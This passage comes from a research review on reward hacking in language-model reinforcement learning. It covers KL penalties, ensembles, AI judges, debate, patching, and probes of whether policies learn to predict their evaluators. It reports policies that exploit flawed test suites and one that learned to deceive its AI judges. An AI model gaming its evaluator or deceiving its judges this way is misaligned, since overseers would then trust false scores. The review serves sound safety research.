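Developers of reasoning models have often dropped the KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues cite GLM-4.5 and Olmo as examples that use rules to check answers, and note that Kimi kept the penalty for stability. In their tests on grade-school mathematics, the penalty's effect depended on the evaluator. When an AI judge graded a 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell to 1.9% without a penalty and reached 55.5% with one. When a rule checked the answers of a 0.5-billion-parameter model, the penalty lowered accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2%. It made almost no difference for the larger model with rule-based checking.

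Their alternative, gradient regularization, lets the policy move freely but favours solutions where small changes to the weights barely affect the reward. It reached 67.8% with the AI judge and 56.2% with the rule, better than the KL penalty in both cases.

Weak penalties have failed to prevent reward hacking. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems that contained a loophole, with β set to 0.001. The model's proxy reward rose to about 0.9 within about 50 steps, while its gold reward fell to zero by the end of the second pass through the data. Under the formula, when β is this small, a reward advantage of 1 can multiply an exploit's odds by e^1000, a number with 435 digits, so the penalty may slow training but rules out almost nothing.

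Moderate penalties have a mixed record. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tried penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1 against an AI judge that gave scores without reasoning first, and every run ended in reward hacking. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) found that a penalty of 0.005 delayed the collapse of training without preventing it in coding models trained on their own certainty instead of an outside score.

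*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports a more encouraging result, in which a method built on a KL penalty with a weight of 0.05 suppressed a coding model's exploitation of its grader. Without regularization, the model exploited the grader in 49.8% of responses. The paper suggests that the penalty gave training fewer chances to sample the exploit and reinforce it.

A policy that almost never samples an exploit may be safe for a while without a KL penalty. Lyu and colleagues used no penalty, and their control runs without planted exploits showed no exploitation. The model rarely sampled exploits and the runs were short, so exploitation might have appeared in a longer run or with a model that had different tendencies.

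### Knowing when to stop

Early stopping works only if someone can tell when the gold reward has peaked. In Deng and colleagues' experiment, the gold reward peaked at 0.505 and had fallen to 0.190 after one pass through the data. Stopping at the peak would have kept a much better model, but a developer couldn't have identified the peak from the proxy reward, which was still rising towards its maximum. Moya and colleagues prove the same point in general, since the training record looks the same whether or not the accepted answers are correct.

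The developer therefore needs a gold signal from outside the training loop, though a small sample can be enough. If an exploit appears in 5% of outputs, a random sample of 100 has a 99.4% chance of including it, and one person can read that many at each checkpoint. This works only if the reader recognizes the exploit.

A stronger AI judge may not be an adequate substitute. Liu and colleagues used a large open model as their gold judge and trained smaller reasoning judges to imitate it. Policies trained against the smaller judges also kept scoring higher with the gold judge, and their scores rose sharply after 700 to 1,000 steps. When the researchers read more than 100 outputs from one policy, they found that it had learned to deceive the judges instead of doing the tasks. That policy also did very well on a public benchmark with a different AI judge, so a developer relying on either score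 would have had reason to continue training.

Where no gold signal exists, measurements of the training process may give some warning of reward hacking. Ackermann and colleagues saw the gradient grow as reward hacking began, though they caution that this might not happen with an exploit that scores well under many small variations. Deng and colleagues compared the main direction of weight changes at steps 20 and 80. The similarity between the two was about 0.8 in a clean run and roughly 0.2 lower in a run with reward hacking. A developer would need a clean run of the same kind to know what is normal.

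Developers can forecast some of the damage before training. Monteiro Paes and colleagues showed that scoring samples from the reference model with both the proxy and a gold evaluator is enough to estimate how much gold reward the optimum would gain at each β. In their tests, the estimates usually stabilized with fewer than 1,000 samples per prompt. But 1,000 samples will usually miss an exploit that appears in 1 of 10,000 samples, and at β = 0.1 that exploit is common enough to dominate the optimized model's outputs.

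### When the evaluator makes enormous errors

The table above assumed that an exploit gains 1 point. If an evaluator occasionally overrates an output by thousands of points, the gain from even a one-in-a-billion exploit can outweigh the penalty. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the outcome depends on how quickly such errors become rarer as they get larger. Errors are heavy-tailed if their probability falls more slowly than any exponential curve, and light-tailed otherwise.

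Suppose the evaluator's error exceeds t with probability 1/t³, a heavy-tailed distribution. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion outputs. A policy that raises their share to 1% gains at least 10 points of average reward, with a KL divergence from the original policy of only 0.15 nats. If it instead produces errors above one million in 1 of every 100,000 outputs, it still gains at least 10 points, but the divergence is only 0.0003 nats. With larger but rarer errors, a policy can gain any amount of reward while keeping the KL divergence arbitrarily small. Nearly all of its outputs stay the same, so their quality doesn't improve.

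With a light tail such as e^(−t), the same change requires about 10 nats of KL divergence in both cases. Kwa and colleagues proved that weakening the KL penalty can raise the gold reward without bound when errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. A deliberate search for high-scoring text also found little to exploit. If the policy had used the best text found in 1% of its outputs, its KL divergence from the original policy would have been 13.35 nats, for a reward gain of about 0.03 points. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so it cannot rule out larger errors. The independence assumption is more doubtful, and Kwa and colleagues think gold reward fell in the 2022 experiments because that assumption failed, even though reward models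 appear to be light-tailed.

Bounded rewards, such as a test suite's score of 0 or 1, avoid the heavy-tail problem, but they don't protect against common exploits. The exploit that went from 1% to 99.6% never scored more than 1.

### Staying where the evaluator is reliable

A KL penalty keeps the policy near the reference model, but the evaluator may be accurate far from that model and wrong close to it. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, instead restrict the policy to outputs that resemble the reward model's training data. They train a model to predict the next token in that data. During reinforcement learning, their method assigns the lowest possible value to any token the data would not support and leaves the estimated values of other tokens unchanged. The policy can then move far from its starting point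 as long as its outputs still resemble that data.

Their measurements support the idea. The reward model agreed with the gold model on 75.91% of comparisons when the policy's responses contained only supported tokens, and on 58.10% for other responses, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The method prevented overoptimization better than the alternatives they tested, but a reward model that is wrong in about a quarter of familiar cases still has many errors that a policy can exploit.

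Deng and colleagues instead restrict how the weights can change. They first train the model briefly on correct solutions and record the main directions in which its weights move. During reinforcement learning, they keep only the part of each update that lies in those directions. After two passes through the data, gold reward was still between 0.51 and 0.53, while under ordinary training it had fallen to zero. This was a preliminary study with one model and one kind of loophole.

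Both methods depend on the data that define the permitted region. A collection of ordinary code could easily contain the divide-by-four function, and a policy confined to what that code supports could still write it.

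## Improving the evaluator with ensembles, stronger judges and patches

Limiting optimization leaves the evaluator's errors in place. Developers can also reduce these errors by combining several evaluators, using a better one, or correcting each flaw as they find it. According to the rule of thumb, this should be enough if the policy works only from habit.

### How an ensemble combines scores

A reward-model ensemble scores each output with several reward models and combines the results. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of doing this. With k models, and R_i for the score from model i, they are:

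mean: (1/k) Σ R_i

minimum: min R_i

mean minus a disagreement penalty: (1/k) Σ R_i − λ × (variance of the scores)

The number λ sets how much disagreement costs. The table applies the formulas to invented scores from five models, with λ at 0.5.

| Answer | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Exploit that one model overrates | 9, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 3.4 | 2 | −0.5 |
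| Exploit that all five overrate | 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

If only one model overrates an exploit, the mean can rank it above the correct answer, because one large error can outweigh four accurate scores. The minimum and the disagreement penalty both rank the correct answer first. If all five models overrate the exploit, every formula ranks it first, since there is no disagreement to penalize.

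An ensemble therefore helps only to the extent that its members make different errors. Suppose five models each accept an exploit 20% of the time, and the developer rewards only what all five accept. If their errors are independent, all five accept the exploit about 0.03% of the time (0.2⁵). But if half of each model's errors come from one shared flaw, that flaw alone makes all five accept the exploit 10% of the time. Adding more models with the same flaw would not lower this figure.

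In a run with 256 responses per step and a policy that produces the exploit in 4% of them, a single model would reward the exploit about twice per step, and the ensemble with the shared flaw about once per step. The independent ensemble would reward it about once every 300 steps. In the main runs of Lyu and colleagues, exploits took hold after at least 234 rewards, which the independent ensemble would take about 70,000 steps to give.

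The acceptance rate can also rise above 10% during training. If the shared flaw depends on something the policy can vary, such as the length of an answer, training favours the versions that all five models accept.

### Two studies of ensembles from 2023

Coste and colleagues found that ensembles removed nearly all overoptimization. They followed the 2022 design of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and ensembles of five smaller reward models. The five reward models had the same training data and differed only in their random seeds. In some runs, they flipped 25% of the preference labels to imitate disagreement among human raters.

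Best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 samples led to no overoptimization when the ensemble used the minimum score or the disagreement penalty. The plain mean score did lead to overoptimization when the labels were noisy. Ensembles improved the final gold score over single reward models by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Using the ensemble's minimum score or penalizing disagreement reduced it, but eliminating it also required a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. With a single reward model, the weight had to be 0.2, which noticeably lowered the policy's performance.

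Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion. They pretrained five language models that differed only in random seed, then fine-tuned each five times, giving 25 reward models for each task and model size. The 25 were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but when two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 outputs, they disagreed more than half the time. Models from the same pretraining run tended to overrate the same outputs.

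The source of an ensemble's variety therefore mattered. In best-of-n summarization with the largest reward models, a single model on average chose outputs that beat the starting policy's 85.3% of the time. An ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning reached 87.3%, and one whose members came from different pretraining runs reached 90%. Overoptimization during reinforcement learning was also rarest with ensembles from different pretraining runs.

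Even these ensembles let some exploits through. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, about half of its answers became lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality, and became shorter and left out numbers when the reward was for factual accuracy. All the ensemble members rewarded these changes, so combining their scores made no difference. The researchers suggest that ensemble members disagree usefully about borderline cases but can all make the same mistake on outputs far from their training data.

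The two studies probably reached different conclusions because their reward models learned from different kinds of data. Coste and colleagues took their labels from the gold model and added random errors, which favour no particular kind of answer. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences, which contain consistent biases. For example, raters slightly preferred longer summaries, and every reward model could learn and exaggerate this preference.

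The choice of model to measure the results may also have affected them. In the study by Coste and colleagues, the gold model both supplied the labels and measured the results, so any flaw that the smaller models learned from it would have counted as quality. Eisenstein and colleagues checked their policies with two evaluators, and the one that had not been trained on the same preference data revealed more reward hacking.

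### What averaging leaves behind

Monteiro Paes and colleagues (2026) prove that averaging reward models works when the models are independent and their errors average to zero for every output. As the number of models n grows, a policy optimized for their mean score approaches the gold reward it would have reached with a perfect evaluator, and the shortfall shrinks at a rate of 1/√n.

The proof has two steps. First, the shortfall is at most a constant times the typical size of the evaluator's error on the reference model's outputs. Second, averaging n independent errors divides their typical size by √n, so using four times as many reward models halves the upper bound on the shortfall.

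By assuming that errors average to zero, the theorem excludes shared flaws, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues leave systematic bias to future work. A simple extension shows what bias would do. Suppose each model's error is the sum of a shared part of size b and an individual part of typical size s. The typical error of the mean is then

√(b² + s²/n)

If b and s are both 1, the typical error is 1.41 for one model and 1.10 for the average of five, and it never falls below 1 however many models are averaged. Five models therefore achieve about three-quarters of the improvement possible from averaging.

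Panels of AI judges have large shared errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation ρ of 0.391 between the errors of nine judges. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

At this correlation, even an unlimited panel would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes (1/0.391). All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

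Varying the judges helps only a little. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that a panel of ten was equivalent to 3.51 independent judges. Changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate shared errors. Two judges that differed only in their seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Both studies measured judges on fixed sets of items. Training would make shared errors a bigger problem, because it moves the policy towards outputs that the judges wrongly accept together.

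*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) examined which of a judge's errors a policy carries over to new questions. Exploits tied to a form of answer carried over, but those tied to one particular answer did not. When judges shared a doubt about a kind of correct answer, the policy learned to refuse questions it could have answered, and replacing the single judge with a jury did not help.

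### Stronger judges

A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers can be a misleading basis for choosing it. Of the two judges that Lyu and colleagues compared, policies more often exploited the more accurate one, which scored 97.9% against 93.3%. Larger judges have gaps as well. One with 35 billion parameters rejected nearly every exploit in the audit but accepted one empty answer on 84.7% of problems.

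At the other extreme, a judge with only half a billion parameters, designed for checking answers, accepted each of the 14 exploits on at most 0.4% of problems. None of the six training runs that used it ended in exploitation. A good evaluator can therefore be enough to prevent exploitation, at least for 300 steps when the exploits are known and the judge has a reference answer.

Many tasks have no reference answer. For such tasks, Liu and colleagues compared judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, trained to imitate their gold judge. Some judges gave a score immediately. Others reasoned in writing first, and most of these had learned from the gold judge's written reasoning. For some of these judges, the table shows how well they agreed with the gold judge on a fixed test, where 100 is perfect, and what happened when policies trained against them.

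| Judge | Agreement | Gold judge's scores revealed reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Yes |
| 14B, no reasoning, with detailed grading criteria | 89.7 | Yes |
| 4B, reasoning, without the gold judge's reasoning to learn from | 85.1 | Yes |
| 4B, reasoning, learned from the gold judge | 85.9 | No |
| 8B, reasoning, learned from the gold judge | 89.3 | No |

The fixed test would have ranked the 14-billion-parameter judge with grading criteria first, although policies exploited it. Among judges that did not reason, larger ones delayed reward hacking and let the gold score peak higher, but every policy trained against them was reward hacking by the end. Versions of the 8-billion-parameter judge that reasoned for an average of 43, 200 and 982 tokens produced progressively better policies, as measured by the gold judge.

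These gains in the gold score were partly illusory, because the policies behind them included the one that had learned to deceive its judges. That policy was trained against the 4-billion-parameter judge, but its exploit also worked on a gold judge about 30 times as large. The policy had only 8 billion parameters, yet it scored 89.6% in creative writing on the public benchmark, ahead of several far more capable models.

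Shared flaws would explain both the success and the deception. A judge that learns from the gold judge's reasoning may also learn its mistakes, so exploits that work on the smaller judge would also work on the gold judge. Policies trained against the other judges found exploits that the gold judge rejected, which made the reward hacking visible. If this explanation is right, the table partly measures how closely each judge's flaws matched the gold judge's.

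### Whether the judge or the gap sets the pace

A judge might resist exploitation because it is good at judging, or because it is much more capable than the policy. The difference matters because policies keep improving. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) tried to separate the two explanations.

Wang trained policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics, pairing them with eight judges in 12 combinations. The judges saw no reference answer. Wang measured a judge's ability by how often, before training, it scored a random correct answer above a random wrong one, and measured the gap between judge and policy by comparing that figure with the policy's accuracy. Wang measured exploitation by how far the judge's false-acceptance rate rose towards 100%.

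Exploitation came sooner when the gap was larger, the opposite of what should happen if the gap sets the pace. The smaller policy and a 3-billion-parameter judge had a gap of 2.40, while the larger policy and a 7-billion-parameter judge had a gap of 1.49. The smaller policy brought its judge's false-acceptance rate halfway to 100% sooner, by a factor of 3.5. Its judge was the less able one, scoring 0.844 against 0.873. A second pair of combinations gave a similar result.

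Across all 12 combinations, more capable judges ended up less exploited (correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Twelve combinations were too few to separate the effect of the judge's ability on the speed of exploitation from the effect of the gap. Ability also depended on more than size. Among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the smaller policy's exploitation levelled off at 37% of the possible rise with a Qwen judge, 67% with a Llama judge and 85% with an OLMo judge.

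No judge in the study prevented exploitation. Even the best one, the Qwen judge, accepted about half of the wrong answers late in training, up from roughly a fifth at the start. Average accuracy on new problems rose by no more than four percentage points in any combination. When Wang rewarded the larger policy for correct answers instead, its accuracy rose by 5.4 points. The wrong answers that the judges accepted were mostly fluent solutions with a faulty setup or an arithmetic slip, which a policy can produce without predicting anything about a judge.

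Wang also tested whether the exploits transferred to a Llama judge that was not used in training. Exploits of the weakest Qwen judge hardly worked on it, while those of the two stronger Qwen judges partly worked, possibly because a stronger judge makes fewer errors of its own, so other judges share a larger proportion of the errors that remain. If so, adding a second judge helps less as the first one improves. The evidence is thin, however, because some answers counted as exploits of the strongest judge were correct.

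Only one of Wang's judges was smaller than the policy it graded, and it could solve the problems about as well as the policy could. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, studied a policy that clearly overtook its judge. They trained a policy of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on harder mathematics problems, with the weaker Flash Lite model as the judge. The reward kept rising while the judge's verdicts became less accurate and the policy's accuracy fell from its peak. When the researchers weakened the judge further, by removing its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words, the policy began exploiting it sooner.

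Their remedy was debate. The same policy also plays a critic, which argues that a solution is wrong, and the judge reads both sides. If the judge's votes give the solution a reward of r, the critic receives 1 − r. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% when correct answers supplied the reward, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Accuracy also stayed near its peak afterwards, which is especially useful when the developer has no gold signal for deciding when to stop.

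In debate, the evaluation can improve during training because the critic learns alongside the solver. When Kenton and colleagues used a fixed critic in preliminary tests, the results were no better than without debate. But the trained critic also learned to exploit the judge, and it won almost every debate until the researchers limited its criticism to 150 words. They consider such exploitation the default outcome of debate training without restrictions like this one. The limit also leaves little room to explain a subtle mistake.

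### What happens after a patch

Patching corrects flaws one at a time. A developer finds an exploit, adds a rule or test that rejects it, and continues training. The patch reduces that exploit's false-acceptance rate, and therefore its exposure, to zero. Every other exploit keeps its exposure, so the model becomes most likely to learn the one with the next-highest exposure.

A patch gains more time when the next exploit earns far fewer rewards per step than the patched one. In the earlier example with a common and a rare exploit, patching the common one would gain nearly 370 steps. If there were also a third exploit that earned 5.5 rewards per step, compared with 6.1 for the common one, the same patch would gain only about five steps.

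Lyu and colleagues tested this by repeating four training runs with one exploit blocked in each. In two runs, they blocked the exploit the judge accepted most often. This didn't change which exploit took hold first, because a different one with higher exposure had come first in the original runs. In the other two, they blocked the exploit that had come first, and another took hold only 10 steps later than the original had in one run and 20 steps later in the other.

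In one of these two runs, the new exploit had the next-highest exposure. In the other, the judge accepted that second-ranked exploit on 30% of problems, barely above its 26% acceptance rate for the starting policy's answers, and the policy adopted the third-ranked exploit instead. The researchers had planted 14 exploits in these policies, so a replacement was always readily available. A policy with fewer exploits would probably give the developer more time.

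Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, continued patching for much longer. They built 72 simulated systems of rules, 32 of them based on real regulations as they stood before legislators or courts closed certain loopholes. A 30-billion-parameter policy model proposed strategies, and a simulator scored the results. After each round, the researchers added an AI-written patch for every loophole that had worked.

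Five of the simulations ran for 100 rounds. Most reached their highest scores early, but the policy kept finding new loopholes until the end. Many patches banned a particular description of a strategy but not its mechanism, so later strategies could comply with the wording and still work the same way.

The policy could read the patches, so it may have planned around them instead of merely keeping what scored well. Two results suggest that training accounted for much of its ability to find loopholes. A version that read its own growing list of patches but never updated its weights rediscovered 43% of the historical loopholes, compared with 61% for the trained policy. The policy also could not reliably predict which of two plans the simulator would score higher.

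Sometimes the evaluator still accepts an exploit after the developer has described it. Liu and colleagues rewrote their gold judge's instructions several times to target the deception they had found, but the judge still missed it.

Patches work best when they cover a whole class of errors. In the leap-year task, a test for 1900 rejects the divide-by-four function but can miss other mistakes. Comparing the function with a reliable calendar for every year from 1600 to 2400 would reject almost any wrong rule, including ones the developer never thought of. Few tasks allow such a complete check. Patches may also lose value faster against a policy that predicts its evaluator, since the policy could search for the next gap instead of finding it by chance.

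### When a better evaluator is enough

An imperfect evaluator can prevent exploitation, since GRPO usually spreads only exploits that score higher than the policy's average answer. On hard problems that average is low, so if an evaluator accepts 20% of all answers, GRPO can still spread an exploit that the evaluator accepts 25% of the time. The small answer-checking judge in Lyu and colleagues' study kept all 14 exploits below the average, and a complete test of the calendar rule would keep wrong rules below it too.

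Where no such check exists, the evidence suggests that better evaluators are not enough when optimization alone finds the exploits. Wang's policies were small and made ordinary mistakes, yet the false-acceptance rate rose whichever judge was used. Better judges slowed the process or limited the damage. Patches delayed exploitation, sometimes by only a few steps.

The main reason for doubt is that evaluators can share flaws. A second language model trained on similar text is likely to make some of the same errors as the first, which limits how much an ensemble gains from adding it. A developer who checks the policy with another AI judge can miss the failure for the same reason. An additional evaluator is more useful if it reaches its verdict in a different way, for example by running the program or comparing the answer with a known solution.

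## How a policy learns to predict its evaluator, and what happens when the evaluator changes

Few of the experiments described so far measured whether the policy could predict its evaluator, so selection alone might explain most of their results. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) measured this directly in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*. They trained coding models against a flawed test suite, tracked what the models could work out about such tests, and changed the evaluator partway through training.

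### Three abilities and three ways to measure them

The main experiments trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen coding model with GRPO on about 3,200 programming-contest problems. The model saw only the problem statements. Its reward was the share of tests its program passed in an incomplete test suite, which also had three known flaws that let a program pass without solving the problem. The gold reward came from a complete test suite and was not used in training.

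A program counted as an exploit if it scored at least 0.8 on the flawed suite and less than 0.1 on the complete one. Under this strict definition, the divide-by-four function would probably not count, because it gives the right answer for most years.

Beigi and colleagues tracked three abilities: judging correctness (whether a program solves the problem), predicting acceptance (whether a flawed evaluator would pass it), and reasoning about exploits (how a program could pass without solving the problem).

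They measured each ability in three ways:

- **Written reasoning.** Two AI judges read what the model wrote before submitting a program and scored the evidence for each ability from 0 to 5.
- **Direct questions.** The researchers showed each checkpoint, or saved copy of the model, the same problems and programs. They asked one question per ability, and the judges scored the answers on the same scale.
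- **Activations.** The researchers recorded the model's internal activations just before it answered a direct question, and looked for a direction that distinguished high-scoring answers from low-scoring ones.

To find such a direction, they took a checkpoint from step 200 and calculated

v = (average activation when the answer scored 4 or 5) − (average activation when it scored 0 or 1)

They then kept v fixed and measured how far the activations of other checkpoints pointed in the direction of v. On new examples, this measure ranked a high-scoring case above a lower-scoring one 85% to 90% of the time, depending on the ability. It did almost as well on kinds of exploit that the researchers had left out when calculating v, so the directions were not just specific to particular exploits.

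Asking the model directly revealed more than reading its reasoning did. About a third of the exploit mechanisms it could identify when asked did not appear in what it wrote while solving problems.

### The order in which the abilities appeared

In its answers to direct questions, the policy passed the researchers' threshold for judging correctness at about step 27, for predicting acceptance at about step 47, and for reasoning about exploits at about step 103. Its activations showed the same order a few steps earlier, at about steps 22, 43 and 96. Sustained exploitation began at about step 164, when at least 25% of programs were exploits in two consecutive evaluations. The pass rate on the complete suite peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%, while exploitation rose to about 65%.

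The model's score for judging correctness passed its threshold misleadingly early, because the judges gave high scores to definite, well-argued verdicts whether or not they were right. At step 40, after the score had passed the threshold, the model's reasoning still classified 82% of a fixed set of exploits as correct solutions. By step 200, it classified only 14% as correct and explicitly identified 74% as incorrect.

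Exploitation also became common at step 164, though individual exploits appeared much earlier. On one problem tracked through training, the model submitted an exploit at step 40 and described it as a legitimate solution. At step 140 it submitted the same exploit, but its reasoning now included an acknowledgment that the program didn't solve the problem but would pass the tests.

The evidence is thin because it comes from one problem, but it suggests how knowledge in the optimization process might be connected to knowledge in the policy. Training may first reward an exploit that the policy produced without recognizing it as one, and the policy may later learn what the exploit is and why it works. Knowledge in the optimization process would then be an early stage of knowledge in the policy.

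### Forecasting exploitation at checkpoints that still look clean

The researchers showed each checkpoint a fixed set of exploits and calculated the share for which its answers scored at least 4 on all three abilities. This combined score passed 35% near step 124, about 40 steps before sustained exploitation began.

They then took 200 checkpoints from before that point and grouped them by combined score and current exploit rate. The table shows each group's average exploit rate 20 steps later.

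| Exploitation now | Low combined score | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 5% | 18% | 37% |
| 5–15% | 12% | 31% | 56% |
| 15–30% | 25% | 48% | 63% |

A checkpoint that did not appear to exploit the tests but had a high score was therefore at greater risk than one that already exploited them fairly often but had a low score. A developer who looked only at the model's programs would have ranked the two in the wrong order.

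However, the table doesn't hold the training step fixed. The combined score rises during training, so among checkpoints with similar exploitation, those with high scores probably came later. The step number alone might forecast some of the same difference. *SimHack* (2026) also found that the initial rate of exploitation does not determine when exploitation takes hold, since a policy that starts with very little exploitation can find an exploit during training and quickly amplify it.

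The combined score and the rate of exploitation also both rose with model size. After training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model had a combined score of 10% and produced exploits 8% of the time. The figures were 62% and 48% for a 7-billion-parameter model, and 78% and 65% for the 14-billion-parameter model.

A policy may not need these three abilities to exploit its evaluator. Lyu and colleagues also used a policy with 1.5 billion parameters, and it readily exploited its judges after the researchers planted exploits in its fine-tuning data. They didn't measure the three abilities, but the smallest model here mostly lacked them. If their policy did too, a policy can exploit its evaluator without them.

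The abilities also do not guarantee exploitation. In a comparison of model families, an instruction-tuned Llama model had the highest combined score (82%) but exploited the tests less often (48%) than the other instruction-tuned models. Beigi and colleagues suggest that its safety training partly explains the lower rate.

### Changing the evaluator at step 180

By step 180, 40% of the main model's programs were exploits and its combined score was 74%. The researchers copied the model and continued training each copy with a different reward, without telling them that anything had changed.

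In three of the copies, the researchers closed two of the three flaws, leaving a different one open in each. Exploitation moved to the open flaw. After 60 more steps, 49%, 54% and 61% of programs in the three copies exploited that flaw, accounting for between 85% and 91% of all exploits. Total exploitation was therefore at least 54% in each copy, higher than before the researchers closed any flaws. The model's answers about the open flaw improved 12 to 17 steps before it began to exploit that flaw more.

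Another copy received the gold reward. Exploitation fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, and programs that passed both test suites recovered towards 49%. The combined score hardly moved, ending at 71%. When the researchers brought back the flawed suite after 80 steps of gold reward, sustained exploitation resumed within 22 steps, whereas it had taken 164 steps to appear in the original training.

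Another copy received random scores between 0 and 1, regardless of what it wrote. Exploitation fell to between 4% and 7%, much as it had with the gold reward. But over 70 steps the combined score also fell, from 74% to about 15%, roughly its level at the start.

### Suppressing a behaviour without removing an ability

An ability can therefore persist under a new evaluator even when the behaviour that relies on it does not, as happened under the gold reward.

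Changing to the gold evaluator nearly stopped exploitation in a model that could explain in detail how flawed tests fail. This fits poorly with the rule of thumb that a better evaluator is not enough once the policy can predict how its work will be scored. However, the gold evaluator was a complete test suite. Exploitation continued with the copies that had two flaws fixed, which are closer to what most developers can achieve.

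The good evaluator also has to stay in place. Developers often train a model in several stages, each with a different evaluator. A model that had learned to exploit the tests in one stage might seem to have stopped after a second stage with a good evaluator, and then exploit the tests in a third stage much sooner than a model with no such history.

Research on forgetting has found a similar gap between what a model does and what it can still represent. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained small models on text from an artificial grammar, then on text that used only some of its rules. The models soon stopped writing with the missing rules, but they could still interpret passages that used them and predict what came next. They lost this ability only after orders of magnitude more training.

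The two changes also depended differently on the learning rate η, which sets the size of each training step:

time to suppress the behaviour ∝ 1/η

time to forget the representation ∝ 1/η²

Halving the learning rate would double the time to suppress the behaviour and quadruple the time to forget the representation. Luo and colleagues attribute the slow forgetting to random noise in the updates, which gradually moves the weights even after the behaviour has stopped changing. They could speed up the forgetting with weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights, and could delay or prevent it by pulling the weights back towards their pretrained values.

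That study involved no evaluator, so it can only suggest an explanation for the results with coding models. If the same process applies, 80 steps of gold reward were too few to remove the ability, and much longer training might erode it. The random-reward result would fit too, because updates based on random scores are almost entirely noise. A developer who keeps a model close to its earlier weights might also preserve abilities the model learned in an earlier stage of training.

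### Whether leftover habits explain the fast return

Exploitation could have returned quickly even if the model had predicted nothing. Under the gold reward, 3% of the model's programs still contained exploits, which by definition would pass the flawed suite. With 256 responses per step, the model would therefore receive 256 × 0.03 ≈ 7.7 rewards per step for exploits as soon as the flawed suite came back.

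The line that Lyu and colleagues fitted to their own runs predicts that an exploit with this exposure takes hold at about step 34. In their six runs with two planted exploits, the first exploit took hold after 62% to 73% of the predicted time. The same ratio here would give step 21 to 25, and the exploit took hold at step 22. The match is partly luck, since the two studies used different models, tasks and definitions of onset. Still, a leftover habit would be enough to bring exploitation back at about this speed.

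Reinforcement learning can also bring back habits that were too rare to notice. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions that a stronger model had written for arithmetic puzzles. They had kept every solution that passed the tests, and about 1.2% of these turned out to be exploits. After fine-tuning, the models almost never exploited the tests. Within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, most of them had begun to, and in two models the rate peaked at 80% to 90%. When they removed the exploits from the fine-tuning data for one of these two models, its rate stayed near zero throughout the same reinforcement learning.

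Exploitation can decline and then return even when the evaluator stays the same. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, on programming problems with an evaluator they could manipulate. The models tried to exploit it from the start but mostly failed, so they went back to solving the problems. They did poorly at this too, and after about step 25 they returned to exploitation with a version that worked. They returned to it sooner when the researchers limited how many correct solutions could count towards each update. On easier problems, one of the models never returned to exploitation.

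Wu and Tang also looked for directions in the models' activations that represented taking shortcuts, deception, and awareness of being evaluated. The shortcut direction tracked exploitation closely, while the other two tracked it weakly and inconsistently. This counts against the idea that these models exploited their evaluator by predicting it. But Wu and Tang derived the directions from pairs of general sentences unrelated to code, so the directions might have missed a more specific ability to predict tests. The models were also much smaller than those for which the coding study found its strongest results.

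The model's move from the closed flaws to the open one also has a simpler explanation. All three flaws had been open for 180 steps, so the model may already have had a habit of exploiting each, and training could then have selected the habit that still worked. Similarly, when Lyu and colleagues blocked the leading exploit, another took over. The model's answers improved before its behaviour changed, which is better evidence of prediction, but two effects of the same training can also appear at different speeds.

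The forecasting table provides some evidence for the ability. The model that had received gold reward resembled a checkpoint with under 5% exploitation and a high combined score, and such checkpoints typically reached 37% exploitation within 20 steps. Checkpoints that were also under 5% but had low scores reached only 5%. But "under 5%" includes rates of both 4% and 0.04%, a hundredfold difference in exposure.

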